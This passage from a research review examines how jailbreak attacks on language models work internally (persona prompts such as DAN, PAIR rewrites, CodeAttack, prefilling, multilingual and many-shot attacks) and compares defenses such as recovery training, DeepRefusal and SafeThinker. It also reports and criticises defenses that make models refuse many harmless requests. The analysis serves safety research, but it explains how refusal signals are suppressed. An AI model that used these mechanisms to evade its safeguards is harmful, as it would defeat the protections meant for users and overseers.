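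Further training in a language usually improves a model's command of the language and its safety together. SeaLLM-v2, which its developers trained further on Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe answers to 6.0% of the MultiJail prompts in Javanese, compared with 26.0% in Bengali and 30.5% in Swahili, neither of which was a target language. Irrelevant answers were also much rarer in Javanese, at 12.4% compared with 59.4% and 64.1%, because the extra training had improved the model's command of the language too.

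Another experiment by Deng and colleagues comes closer to separating the explanations. They fine-tuned ChatGPT on question-and-answer pairs in English and the nine MultiJail languages, and varied the share in which the assistant declined an unsafe request. The remaining pairs showed it answering ordinary questions. On a sample of MultiJail prompts without a persona jailbreak, these were the results:

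| Share of safety examples | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 93.0% |
| 70% | 95.3% |
| 100% | 97.7% |

All four versions were trained on examples of an assistant replying in these languages, but the versions whose examples included refusals were clearly safer. If a weak assistant persona were the main problem, ordinary examples alone should have helped a lot. They don't seem to have done so, since the original ChatGPT had given safe answers to 86.9% of the full set. The comparison is rough, because the samples differ and a few hundred training pairs may be too few to strengthen a persona. Still, it suggests that the model specifically lacked training in refusing requests in those languages, as mismatched generalization predicts.

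## What the attacks have in common inside the model

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies of a single kind of attack, and each study used its own models, directions and layers. If one study finds a weak refusal signal and another finds a weak harmfulness signal, the difference may come from the attacks or only from how the signals were measured. A few studies have measured several attacks in the same models, which allows a fairer comparison.

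### Signals in the prompt and in the answer

*HARC* compares three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. DAN is a persona prompt that circulated online. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. CodeAttack puts the request inside a code-completion task.

The researchers followed Zhao and colleagues in reading harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the formatting tokens after it. They then looked for the same two concepts in the model's answers. This required harmful answers, which a model that refuses doesn't supply, so they removed the refusal direction and recorded what the model wrote. If $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation over the first 32 tokens of an answer, the two new directions, before scaling to length one, are

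$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{refusal}} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}}$$

At layer 27 of Llama, the prompt and the answer had similar harmfulness directions and similar refusal directions, but the harmfulness directions were nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions. At layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single line. Someone who looked only at layer 12 would conclude that harmfulness and refusal are the same thing.

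These are the readings for Llama at layer 27, using only attacks that succeeded:

| Input | Harmfulness, prompt | Refusal, prompt | Both signals, answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Strong |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Negative | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Near zero | Suppressed | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive | Weak |

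The result for DAN agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that, in role-play prompts, the harm signal appears at the request but weakens before the answer. By contrast, PAIR's rewrites registered as even less harmful than harmless requests, perhaps because they resemble educational or safety-minded questions. The refusal direction was still active, but the model complied. The paper reports that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction in the prompt, but its own measurements of PAIR contradict this.

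The pattern is less clear in Qwen. CodeAttack again looked like a harmless request, but DAN and PAIR both had moderate to high readings for harmfulness and refusal. A persona attack therefore does not have the same signature in every model.

The readings from the answers support part of the early-token explanation. Under DAN and PAIR, the model kept writing harmful text even though the harmfulness signal was strong. This is expected if training taught the model to refuse at the start of an answer but not to stop later.

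The recovery during the answer may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers took each reading at the token where that type of input scored highest. For CodeAttack, the refusal reading was moderately positive at the selected token, but a separate profile across layers shows negative values in Llama's late layers, so even the sign depends on the method. The prompt directions may partly track differences in form, because the harmful examples came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. A prompt that ends in code could therefore score low on harmfulness because of its format.

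### Training the two signals together

If some attacks suppress refusal and leave harmfulness intact, a model that always activated the two together should resist them. The researchers trained models to do this. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}}), \qquad m = 0.5$$

where each $p$ is the cosine similarity between the model's activation and the corresponding direction. A prompt with 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the refusal term, so training pushes refusal up. For harmless prompts, the loss penalizes any positive similarity. The researchers applied the same loss to answers, trained the model on ordinary refusals, and penalized changes in its behavior on harmless inputs.

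The researchers report the results as attack success rates, but the numbers are average severity scores. A judge graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to a range of 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 could mean half of the attacks succeeded completely or all of them succeeded halfway. The table also includes PAP, which rewrites requests persuasively, and DeepInception, which uses nested fictional scenes.

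| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after | Llama-3.1-70B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470, 0.060 | 0.748, 0.140 | 0.785, 0.008 |
| PAP | 0.655, 0.010 | 0.728, 0.040 | 0.788, 0.005 |
| DeepInception | 0.245, 0.010 | 0.637, 0.010 | 0.213, 0.000 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350, 0.290 | 0.417, 0.340 | 0.688, 0.242 |

The training nearly eliminated three of the attacks but had little effect on CodeAttack in the smaller models. It did not make the models more cautious overall. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals fell from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. There are no results for DAN, the attack with the clearest gap between harmfulness and refusal. The researchers also used fixed attack prompts. PAIR normally revises its prompts in response to the target's answers, and it might have done better against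 the trained models with those revisions.

CodeAttack prompts still looked harmless inside the models after training. The researchers say this is because the prompts barely activate either direction, which leaves the loss with almost no gradient. But that doesn't follow from their formula, because the gradient of a cosine similarity $p$ is proportional to $\sqrt{1-p^2}$, which is largest when $p$ is zero. The training data also contained none of the CodeAttack test prompts. More likely, training on plain requests taught the models to refuse when they detect harm, which doesn't help with prompts in which they detect hardly any.

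Coupling the signals accounts for only part of the improvement. In Llama, ordinary refusal training with the penalty for changed behavior lowered the average score on PAIR, PAP and CodeAttack from 0.492 to 0.233. Adding the coupling loss lowered the average further, to 0.120 when applied in the prompt alone, 0.113 in the answer alone, and 0.120 in both. Coupling in the answer worked best against CodeAttack, with a score of 0.220, as one might expect of an attack whose harm registers only once the answer has begun. But in Qwen, coupling in the prompt worked better against CodeAttack than coupling in the answer, with a score of 0.270 compared with 0.330.

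### Using one attack to undo another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested more directly whether attacks share a mechanism. They asked whether reversing one attack's effect on a model's activations would also stop other attacks. They started with 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they ran the same requests with and without the jailbreak and averaged the difference in activations:

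$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big(\mathbf{a}(x \text{ with jailbreak } j) - \mathbf{a}(x)\big)$$

The researchers took these activations from a middle layer at the end of the instruction. They then subtracted each vector while the model answered prompts that had previously jailbroken it, including prompts of other types. The table gives the average share of these prompts that still worked, compared with 100% without steering. For the middle column, the researchers first removed the part of each vector that lay along a harmfulness direction.

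| Model | Jailbreak vector | Vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

A vector from one attack could stop attacks with different wording. One from an optimized suffix, which is a string of nonsense, stopped every type of attack tested on both Vicuna models and Qwen. In most of these models, the main thing the attacks share seems to be that they suppress the harmfulness signal. Something else must matter too, because the vectors still had some effect with the harmfulness part removed, and in MPT they worked almost as well without it.

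How much an attack lowered the harmfulness signal did not predict how often it succeeded. On Qwen, a prompt that casts the model as an evil confidant barely lowered the signal but succeeded about 96% of the time. As with DAN in Llama, the model largely recognized the harm but did not refuse.

Ball and colleagues' harmfulness direction may also largely reflect refusal. They measured it at the end of the instruction, and they acknowledge earlier evidence that activations around that point encode the decision to refuse. When they averaged over all prompt tokens instead, the attacks lowered the signal less in every model except MPT. The attacks' apparent shared effect on recognizing harm could therefore partly be an effect on refusal.

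Subtracting a vector that points away from refusal amounts to adding refusal, which could stop any attack. For the main experiment, the researchers did not report refusals of harmless requests, the usual control for this. They did measure general knowledge, and accuracy fell by up to 16 points in Qwen, the model in which steering worked best among those they tested most fully. Adding the vectors made models comply with harmful requests much more often than adding random vectors did, which suggests that steering did not simply disrupt the models. The vectors can therefore increase or decrease refusal, but they may do so without reversing whatever each attack changed.

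### Predicting which attacks succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion, that different attacks exploit different features. They made 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and trained probes to predict from activations at the last token of the prompt whether each attempt would succeed. When the training and test sets contained the same attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

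The researchers then left one attack method out of training and tested the probes on it, repeating this for each of the ten most successful methods. Across probe types, average accuracy was 41% to 64% for four of the five models and 74% to 79% for the fifth, Ministral-8B, which the researchers describe as having no explicit safety training.

A probe can have low accuracy on a new attack even if that attack works the same way as familiar ones. Attack methods vary greatly in how often they succeed. On Ministral, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%. A probe can therefore do well on familiar methods by learning to recognize the ones that often succeed, without learning why they succeed. Recognizing those methods doesn't help with one it wasn't trained on.

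A probe could also learn the right feature and still fail on a new attack. Suppose it predicts success for any score above zero, and that on familiar attacks successful attempts score 1 and failed ones score −1. If the text of a new attack adds 3 to every score, successes score 4 and failures score 2, so the probe predicts that every attempt will succeed. If half of them do, its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, even though its scores still separate successes from failures perfectly. Measuring how well the probes rank attempts, with AUROC for example, would help distinguish this shift in scores from a real difference in mechanism.

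In another experiment, Kirch and colleagues used the probes to steer five models on 100 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Average compliance was 21.0% without steering, 41.0% when they steered toward what a nonlinear probe associated with jailbreak success, and 4.8% when they steered away from it. The probes had therefore learned something that affects compliance in general, not just features of particular attacks. This fits the view that attacks have something in common, though the researchers emphasize the differences. They also say that a universal feature might exist that their probes could not detect.

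### Transfer between models

A prompt that jailbreaks one model often works on another. If researchers could predict when this happens, they would learn something about what the prompt exploits. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 33 attack strategies on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, collecting ten answers to every prompt.

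They measured similarity using only harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then calculated how much these sets of neighbors overlapped between models. When two models were very similar, a prompt's average success on one was always a good predictor of whether it could jailbreak the other. For less similar pairs, the accuracy of this prediction varied.

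The researchers also made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. They mixed in the imitator's own refusals to preserve its safety training, but used none of the other model's answers to harmful requests. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then transferred better to the model it had imitated.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent their input, one more fundamental than a failure of safety training to generalize. The experiment shows that ordinary representations matter, but it doesn't rule out mismatched generalization, because how far safety training generalizes must depend on which inputs a model represents as similar. Two models that represent a disguised request as similar to the same harmless prompts could both fail to apply their safety training to it. The evidence favors explanations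 based on how a model processes the prompt over an explanation based only on the first words of the answer. It is weaker evidence on whether different kinds of attack work in the same way.

### Different routes to a weak refusal

The findings of a shared mechanism and of separate ones are easier to reconcile if attacks weaken refusal in different ways but usually end with a refusal signal too weak to control the start of the answer. Suppose that the strength of refusal is

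$$r = wh + c$$

where $h$ is how harmful the request registers, $w$ is how strongly that signal affects refusal, and $c$ is any other influence from the context. Let the model refuse when $r$ is above 2.5. With invented values, several kinds of attack can defeat it:

| Request | $h$ | $w$ | $c$ | $r$ | $r$ after adding 3 | $r$ after doubling $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
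| Persona attack | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Code attack | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Many compliant examples | 5 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Adding 3 to the refusal signal stops every attack, whatever caused the weakness, so a vector from one attack could easily counter the others, as Ball and colleagues found. But adding 3 also makes the model refuse the harmless request. Doubling $w$ stops the persona attack without making the model refuse the harmless request, but it does not stop the code attack, much as in the training results from *HARC*. A probe that had learned to detect a low $h$ would miss the persona attack, which could explain some of the probe failures that Kirch and colleagues found.

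Other comparisons suggest that many attacks weaken refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts make a model's activations less similar to the refusal direction. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested seven attacks on five models and found that jailbreaks shifted the models' representations toward those of safe prompts. The attacks also weakened components that favor refusal and strengthened those that favor an affirmative answer.

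Zhao and colleagues found more variation in whether the harmfulness signal inside a model stays intact during a jailbreak. They compared optimized suffixes, persuasive rewrites and prompt templates, and the signal stayed intact most clearly with persuasive rewrites. On Qwen2, a classifier that used this signal detected 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, detected only 17.8%.

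This seems to conflict with the result for PAIR in Llama, where rewriting the request removed the harmfulness signal. PAIR and the persuasion attack rewrite requests differently, but the model may also matter, since PAIR's harmfulness reading was moderate to high in Qwen2.5. The same attack may remove the harmfulness signal in one model but only keep the signal from leading to a refusal in another.

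Zhao and colleagues found that even retraining a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal. They also found that refusal directions were more alike across categories of risk than harmfulness directions were, as one would expect if a model represents different kinds of harm differently but refuses them all through much the same mechanism.

PAIR is the main exception. In Llama, the refusal direction was still active at the end of PAIR prompts, so a missing refusal signal can't explain why the model complied. The signal may have been too weak to cause a refusal, or the direction may not have captured what the model uses to decide. Steering PAIR prompts along the refusal direction and measuring how much more steering is needed to produce a refusal would help distinguish these explanations. A shared last step fits most of the measurements, but it has not yet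 been established as a rule.

### The five kinds of attack compared

The table applies the first three of the four tests, using the comparative studies and the studies of single kinds of attack. "Not measured" means only that it was not measured in these studies. Other researchers may have measured it.

| Attack | Does the model register the harm? | Does its state change before the answer? | Does restoring the state restore refusal? |
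|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Yes in most tests, at the request itself | Yes, the refusal signal usually weakens | Often, but refusals of harmless requests can rise too |
| Many-shot | Not measured separately from refusal | Yes, it drifts toward the state for harmless prompts | Not measured |
| Escalation | Unclear, because probes disagree | Yes, a compliant opening becomes much more likely | Not measured |
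| Encoded requests | Hardly at all for code tasks; for ciphers, it depends on whether the model can read them | Yes for code tasks; not measured for Base64 | Not measured |
| Low-resource languages | Usually, but the signal is weaker than in English | Yes, fewer requests reach the range that leads to refusal | Partly, including in a test with harmless requests |

The second column of answers is the most consistent and counts most against the strong form of the early-token explanation. Every row has some evidence that the model has changed before it writes anything. The evidence for escalation is the most limited, because it comes mainly from the probabilities of two opening words in one mild task.

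As the last column shows, there is little causal evidence outside role-play and translation. The closest evidence for many-shot prompting comes from Ball and colleagues, who used steering vectors from other attacks to stop an attack containing a few examples in Qwen. But a few examples may not act like several hundred, and the researchers say that longer sequences could work through a different process. They left out Base64 and attacks over several turns.

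A single attack often represents a whole row. CodeAttack disguises a request as a programming task but doesn't require the model to decode a cipher, so measurements taken under it may not apply to Base64. DAN openly tells the model to become a different character, while Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play prompts use respectable professionals. Most of the models are also small. *HARC* applied its training method to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but it compared signals under attack in models with 7 and 8 billion. Size may matter, since without any extra training CodeAttack scored nearly twice as high on Llama-3.1-70B as on the 8-billion-parameter version.

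## Whether deeper refusal training stops these attacks

If jailbreaks succeed because refusal is shallow, training a model to refuse later in its answer should weaken all of them, including those that don't manipulate the answer's opening. Qi and colleagues' recovery training nearly stopped prefilling attacks but only partly helped against a request hidden in code. Several groups have since repeated that training, or made refusal last in some other way, and then tested the models against other attacks. None of them tested many-shot prompting. One group tested escalation and another tested low-resource languages, but neither tried recovery training by itself against those attacks. The groups tested role-play and encoded requests somewhat more.

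### Recovery training with the data held fixed

Recovery training gives the model more refusals as well as later ones, so either change could explain a drop in attack success. *Beyond Surface Alignment* separates the two effects. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 harmless conversations and 500 examples meant to limit needless refusals. In ordinary refusal training, every refusal came at the start of the answer. Recovery training used the same data but added cases in which the refusal followed the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

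They attacked the models with prefilling, hand-written jailbreak templates (the closest these tests come to role-play), and CodeAttack. The last column of the table shows results for their own method, DeepRefusal.

| Model and attack | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Recovery training | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prefilling | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, templates | 7.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
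| Llama 3 8B, code | 87.1% | 58.8% | 46.7% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, prefilling | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, templates | 7.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, code | 49.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B, prefilling | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B, templates | 82.8% | 17.7% | 10.1% | 1.5% |
| Mistral 7B, code | 86.5% | 77.5% | 92.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemma 7B, prefilling | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
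| Gemma 7B, templates | 10.6% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 7B, code | 89.6% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 0.0% |

The most important comparison is between ordinary refusal training and recovery training, shown in the two middle columns. Averaged over the four models, prefilling succeeded 62% of the time after ordinary training and 1% after recovery training. For the code attack, the averages were 53% and 54%. Adversarial suffixes, which use the prompt to target the opening of the response, fell between these two results, at 56% and 28%. We can learn little from the templates, because ordinary training had already reduced their success rate to about 6%.

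This result counts against the strong claim, at least for requests disguised as code. On average, the improvement came from adding more refusals, and placing some of them later in the response added nothing. This also changes how to read Qi and colleagues' finding that recovery training lowered the code attack's success by 29 percentage points. Here, ordinary refusal training with no recovery examples lowered it by 28 points on Llama 3. The models differ, but a drop of that size evidently doesn't require deeper refusals.

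Yuan and colleagues' DeRTa, another method from 2025 for teaching models to refuse partway through an answer, is missing from this comparison.

### Training without a reliable refusal signal

DeepRefusal goes further than recovery training. Because jailbreak prompts weaken the refusal direction, the researchers remove that direction at random during training and make the model refuse anyway. At layer $l$ and token $t$, the activation $\mathbf{h}$ becomes

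$$\mathbf{h}_{l,t} \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_{l,t} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\, \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{l,t}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are random switches that each equal 1 with probability $p$. With $p$ at 0.5, the researchers' choice, a given activation loses its refusal component a quarter of the time. The model also sees the harmful openings from recovery training, so it has to find its way to a refusal from a bad start and with an unreliable internal signal.

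On Llama 3 8B they tested each ingredient alone:

| Added to ordinary refusal training | Prefilling | Code | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| Harmful openings | 3.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Removal of the refusal direction | 83.7% | 5.2% | 50.0% |
| Both | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Training on harmful openings stopped prefilling attacks but did little against the code attack, while removing the direction stopped the code attack but did nothing against prefilling. If both attacks exploited the same weakness, either remedy should have helped against both. We would expect these results if prefilling acts on the answer and the code attack acts on the model's state before the answer. Suffix attacks needed both remedies, which is consistent with their acting on both.

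This isn't conclusive. The pattern doesn't hold in every model, since DeepRefusal barely helped Mistral against the code attack. The researchers also didn't give the trained models harmless requests in the same code format, so we can't tell whether a model recognized the harm or had learned to refuse prompts in that format. Of ordinary harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama 3 refused 20.0% after recovery training and 29.0% after DeepRefusal. When the researchers removed the direction more often, with $p$ at 1, the rate rose to 49.5%.

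They also tried DeepRefusal on translated requests, with 440 prompts per language and no training in the languages concerned.

| Language | Llama 3 8B, before and after | Mistral 7B, before and after | Gemma 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 20.2%, 0.5% | 8.9%, 3.2% | 16.6%, 1.1% |
| Marathi | 29.3%, 0.5% | 21.4%, 5.9% | 24.6%, 3.9% |
| Malayalam | 28.2%, 0.7% | 24.6%, 5.9% | 12.1%, 0.9% |
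| French | 22.3%, 0.2% | 57.3%, 4.6% | 18.9%, 0.7% |

The drops are large, but they don't show that depth was the problem. There are no figures for ordinary refusal training or for recovery training alone in these languages, and none for harmless requests. The original models also weren't consistently worse in the lower-resource languages. Mistral gave harmful answers far more often in French than in Tamil, quite possibly because it couldn't write useful Tamil.

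### A recovery-trained copy of the model

*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result for recovery training. Its system first estimates how risky a request is. It refuses clearly harmful requests with a fixed message and sends apparently safe ones to a copy of the model trained with Qi and colleagues' recovery method, using the same settings. For uncertain requests, it runs the original model and the copy side by side. When their next-token predictions diverge, the copy takes over. Otherwise, the system blends the two.

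The researchers also tested the recovery-trained copy without the rest of the system, on Llama 3 8B. They used DeepInception as the role-play attack and followed Wei and colleagues for the encoded requests.

| Attack on Llama 3 8B | No defense | Recovery-trained copy alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 81.5% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 68.5% | 0.6% | 4.5% |
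| DeepInception | 23.0% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Encoded requests | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.2% |

Recovery training removed about 70% of the role-play attack's successes and nearly 80% of the successes with encoded requests. That is more than it achieved against code in the four-model comparison, and someone who favors the early-token explanation could fairly cite it as support. But Fang and colleagues did not train a comparison copy on the same requests with every refusal at the start. Half of the recovery examples are ordinary refusals, and those alone may account for much of the reduction. The result for encoded requests is also less certain because the study doesn't separate refusals from answers in which the model misread the encoding.

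The full system also did better on Qwen2.5-7B, where DeepInception fell from 84.8% to 0.7% and encoded requests from 43.2% to 9.4%. These figures are even weaker evidence about depth, since the risk estimate and the blending contribute to them. All the tests were in English, and Fang and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks to future work.

### A second chance to refuse

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) restarts the assistant's turn partway through an answer instead of retraining the model to refuse late. At regular intervals, the software interrupts the answer, inserts the formatting tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards them and resumes the answer. A second version skips the trial continuation and applies a linear classifier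 to the model's activations at the inserted tokens.

Deeper refusal training works well against long prefills. When prefilled with 500 harmful tokens, Gemma 2 9B almost never refused, while a recovery-trained version refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Inserting the formatting tokens raised refusals to between 79% and 94%, and the classifier caught nearly everything. The classifier's score may be somewhat inflated, because the harmful answers used to train it and those used as prefills both came from a jailbroken GPT model.

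This method leaves refusal shallow but uses it more than once. A model that complied the first time can refuse the second time because the answer by then contains harmful text. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations at the formatting tokens overlapped for harmful and harmless conversations before the answer began, and they separated as the answer grew. An attack that disguises the request may therefore succeed at the start and still fail once the answer is openly harmful.

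Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial suffixes and three attacks that search for effective wordings of a request, but none of the five families as such. Against Gemma 2, these attacks succeeded more than half the time on average, and the classifier lowered their average success rate to 2%. Recovery training was much less effective. AutoDAN, one of the wording attacks, succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained Gemma, compared with 92% against the original.

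Extending the method to the five families isn't straightforward. An answer in a cipher may never state the harmful content in plain text. A many-shot prompt already contains hundreds of assistant turns that open with compliance, so one more set of formatting tokens might prompt another compliant answer. Nobody seems to have checked either case.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues traced shallow refusal to the training data. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason that lies in the learning process. A language model tends to continue whatever it has begun, a tendency they call autoregressive consistency. Formally, after some position $t_c$ the base model is nearly certain of each next token in a training answer:

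$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

The usual training loss for a token that the model gives probability $p$ is $-\log p$. The slope of this loss with respect to the token's score, before the scores become probabilities, is $-(1-p)$. Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and a word in the middle of the same refusal 0.95. The size of the slope is then 0.98 for the first word and 0.05 for the later one. Training therefore changes how refusals begin but barely changes the rest, which the model could already write. Recovery examples avoid this problem because a refusal is improbable after a harmful opening, which makes the slope steep there.

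Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for two standard training methods, assuming that the base model is nearly certain of the later tokens. Real models are less certain. In the two Llama base models they measured, token probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but the researchers consider values around 0.5 already high for ordinary prose. At 0.5, the push is about half as strong as at the first token, so the effect should be weaker in practice than in the theorem.

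If a model continues whatever it has begun, the start of the answer shouldn't be the only vulnerable place. To test this, Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in an answer that had so far been a refusal. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat with passages of 50 tokens:

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
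| Recovery from harmful openings | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from passages inserted later | 11.0% | 3.4% |

A refusal that had already run for many tokens gave no protection. Recovery training helped here too, but less than it did at the start. "A few tokens deep" therefore describes the weakness incompletely, because safety depends on whether the model can break off from harmful text wherever it appears. Training on inserted passages also lowered the success rate of suffixes from 34.5% to 2.5%, but there was no comparison with ordinary refusal training, and Lyu and colleagues tested none of the five families.

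Independent evidence supports the idea that prefilling exploits ordinary continuation. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the prefilled words. In a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. A base model has no safety training to suppress, so most of the prefill's effect must come from a more general mechanism. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, found that some attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat favor refusal and others favor continuation. In an attack much like prefilling, amplifying three refusal heads lowered the success rate on one set of requests from 58% to 16%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 92%. They generated only 32 tokens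 per answer, so their experiment shows how answers begin but not whether they later return to refusing.

The five families also give the model text that it may tend to continue, whether a scene, a run of compliant replies or its own earlier answers, but this text comes before the answer. Training a model to break off from a harmful passage within its answer may not help if the model has no reason to regard the context as harmful.

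### Reading the harm signal and steering with it

Kwon's study also tests a different remedy, a monitor trained on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. A prefill can't disturb this monitor because it doesn't change the activations over the prompt. Although the monitor flagged 12% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, it flagged all the attacked requests and none of the ordinary harmless ones. This perfect result depends on familiar wording, as the monitor's average score was 0.97 on harmful requests from the same source as its training data but 0.49 on those from another source.

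Steering the model with the same direction worked much worse. The best setting restored refusal for 83% of harmful requests but made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones. At a fixed strength, adding the direction everywhere restored 58% of refusals and made the model refuse 40% of harmless requests, while adding it only to the answer's tokens restored 48% and made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests.

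For prefilling, these experiments support the early-token explanation and show that the critical early stretch is several tokens long. Kwon added the harm direction to different parts of a window made up of the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding it to the first half restored 42% of refusals, as much as adding it to the whole window, while adding it to the second half restored only 6%. Adding it only at the first position of the answer restored 9%.

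The monitor's guarantee doesn't extend to the five families, as Kwon acknowledges, because each changes the prompt or the conversation before it, and therefore the activations the monitor reads. A monitor might still do well against some of them, such as role-play prompts that leave the harm signal intact at the request, but that would have to be measured. The models were also small, mostly between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters.

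### Deciding before answering

The remedy built for escalation deliberately intervenes early. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, reason that if the start of an answer largely determines the rest, a defense works best there. Their model begins every turn by assessing what the user actually wants and whether helping could cause harm. It then writes an explicit decision to comply or refuse before replying.

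They trained it by reinforcement learning on conversations from five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, mixed equally with harmless conversations. Because the researchers know which conversations grew out of harmful requests, they can compute the reward with a simple rule that checks whether the decision in the last turn is right and whether a reply follows it, without needing a judge to read the reply.

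The table shows the results with this rule. The first row for each model is an average over five test sets, and the second covers attacks written by people. The third gives refusals on XSB, a collection of harmless requests that models often refuse.

| Model and test | Original | New format, untrained | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers, average | 40.1% | 33.7% | 9.6% |
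| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers, human attacks | 62.0% | 55.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless requests refused | 30.0% | 33.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, harmful answers, average | 53.9% | 28.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, harmful answers, human attacks | 77.7% | 53.1% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, harmless requests refused | 15.6% | 37.9% | 56.8% |

Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but refusing more than half of a set of harmless requests is a much larger loss than that, even if the set is deliberately difficult. Some of the model's improved resistance to attacks must come from general caution.

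Only part of the improvement comes from the extra data. Fine-tuning Llama on safe replies to the same conversations lowered its average rate of harmful answers only to 24.1%. The decision seems essential. When the researchers removed it and kept the assessment, the trained Llama did worse against human attackers than the original model. Forcing the decision to "refuse" produced a safe reply every time, even before training.

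Making the model judge the conversation before replying produced a large improvement against escalation, without requiring refusals deep in the answer. The assessment lets the model consider where the user's questions have been leading before it answers the latest one. This result fits the early-token explanation's emphasis on the opening of the answer, but conflicts with the strong claim that deeper refusals are needed.

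However, these tests used fixed attack scripts, while a real escalation attack adapts to each reply. Ma and colleagues list adaptive attackers as an open problem. They also tested no other family.

### From a remedy to a cause

If recovery training stops an attack, that does not by itself show that the attack worked because refusal was shallow. The training also shows the model more harmful requests and more refusals, so the model may have become better at recognizing harm or merely more suspicious. Ordinary refusal training, which does not make refusal deeper, cut the code attack's success rate on Llama 2 from 49.0% to 0.4%, but the resulting model refused 51% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

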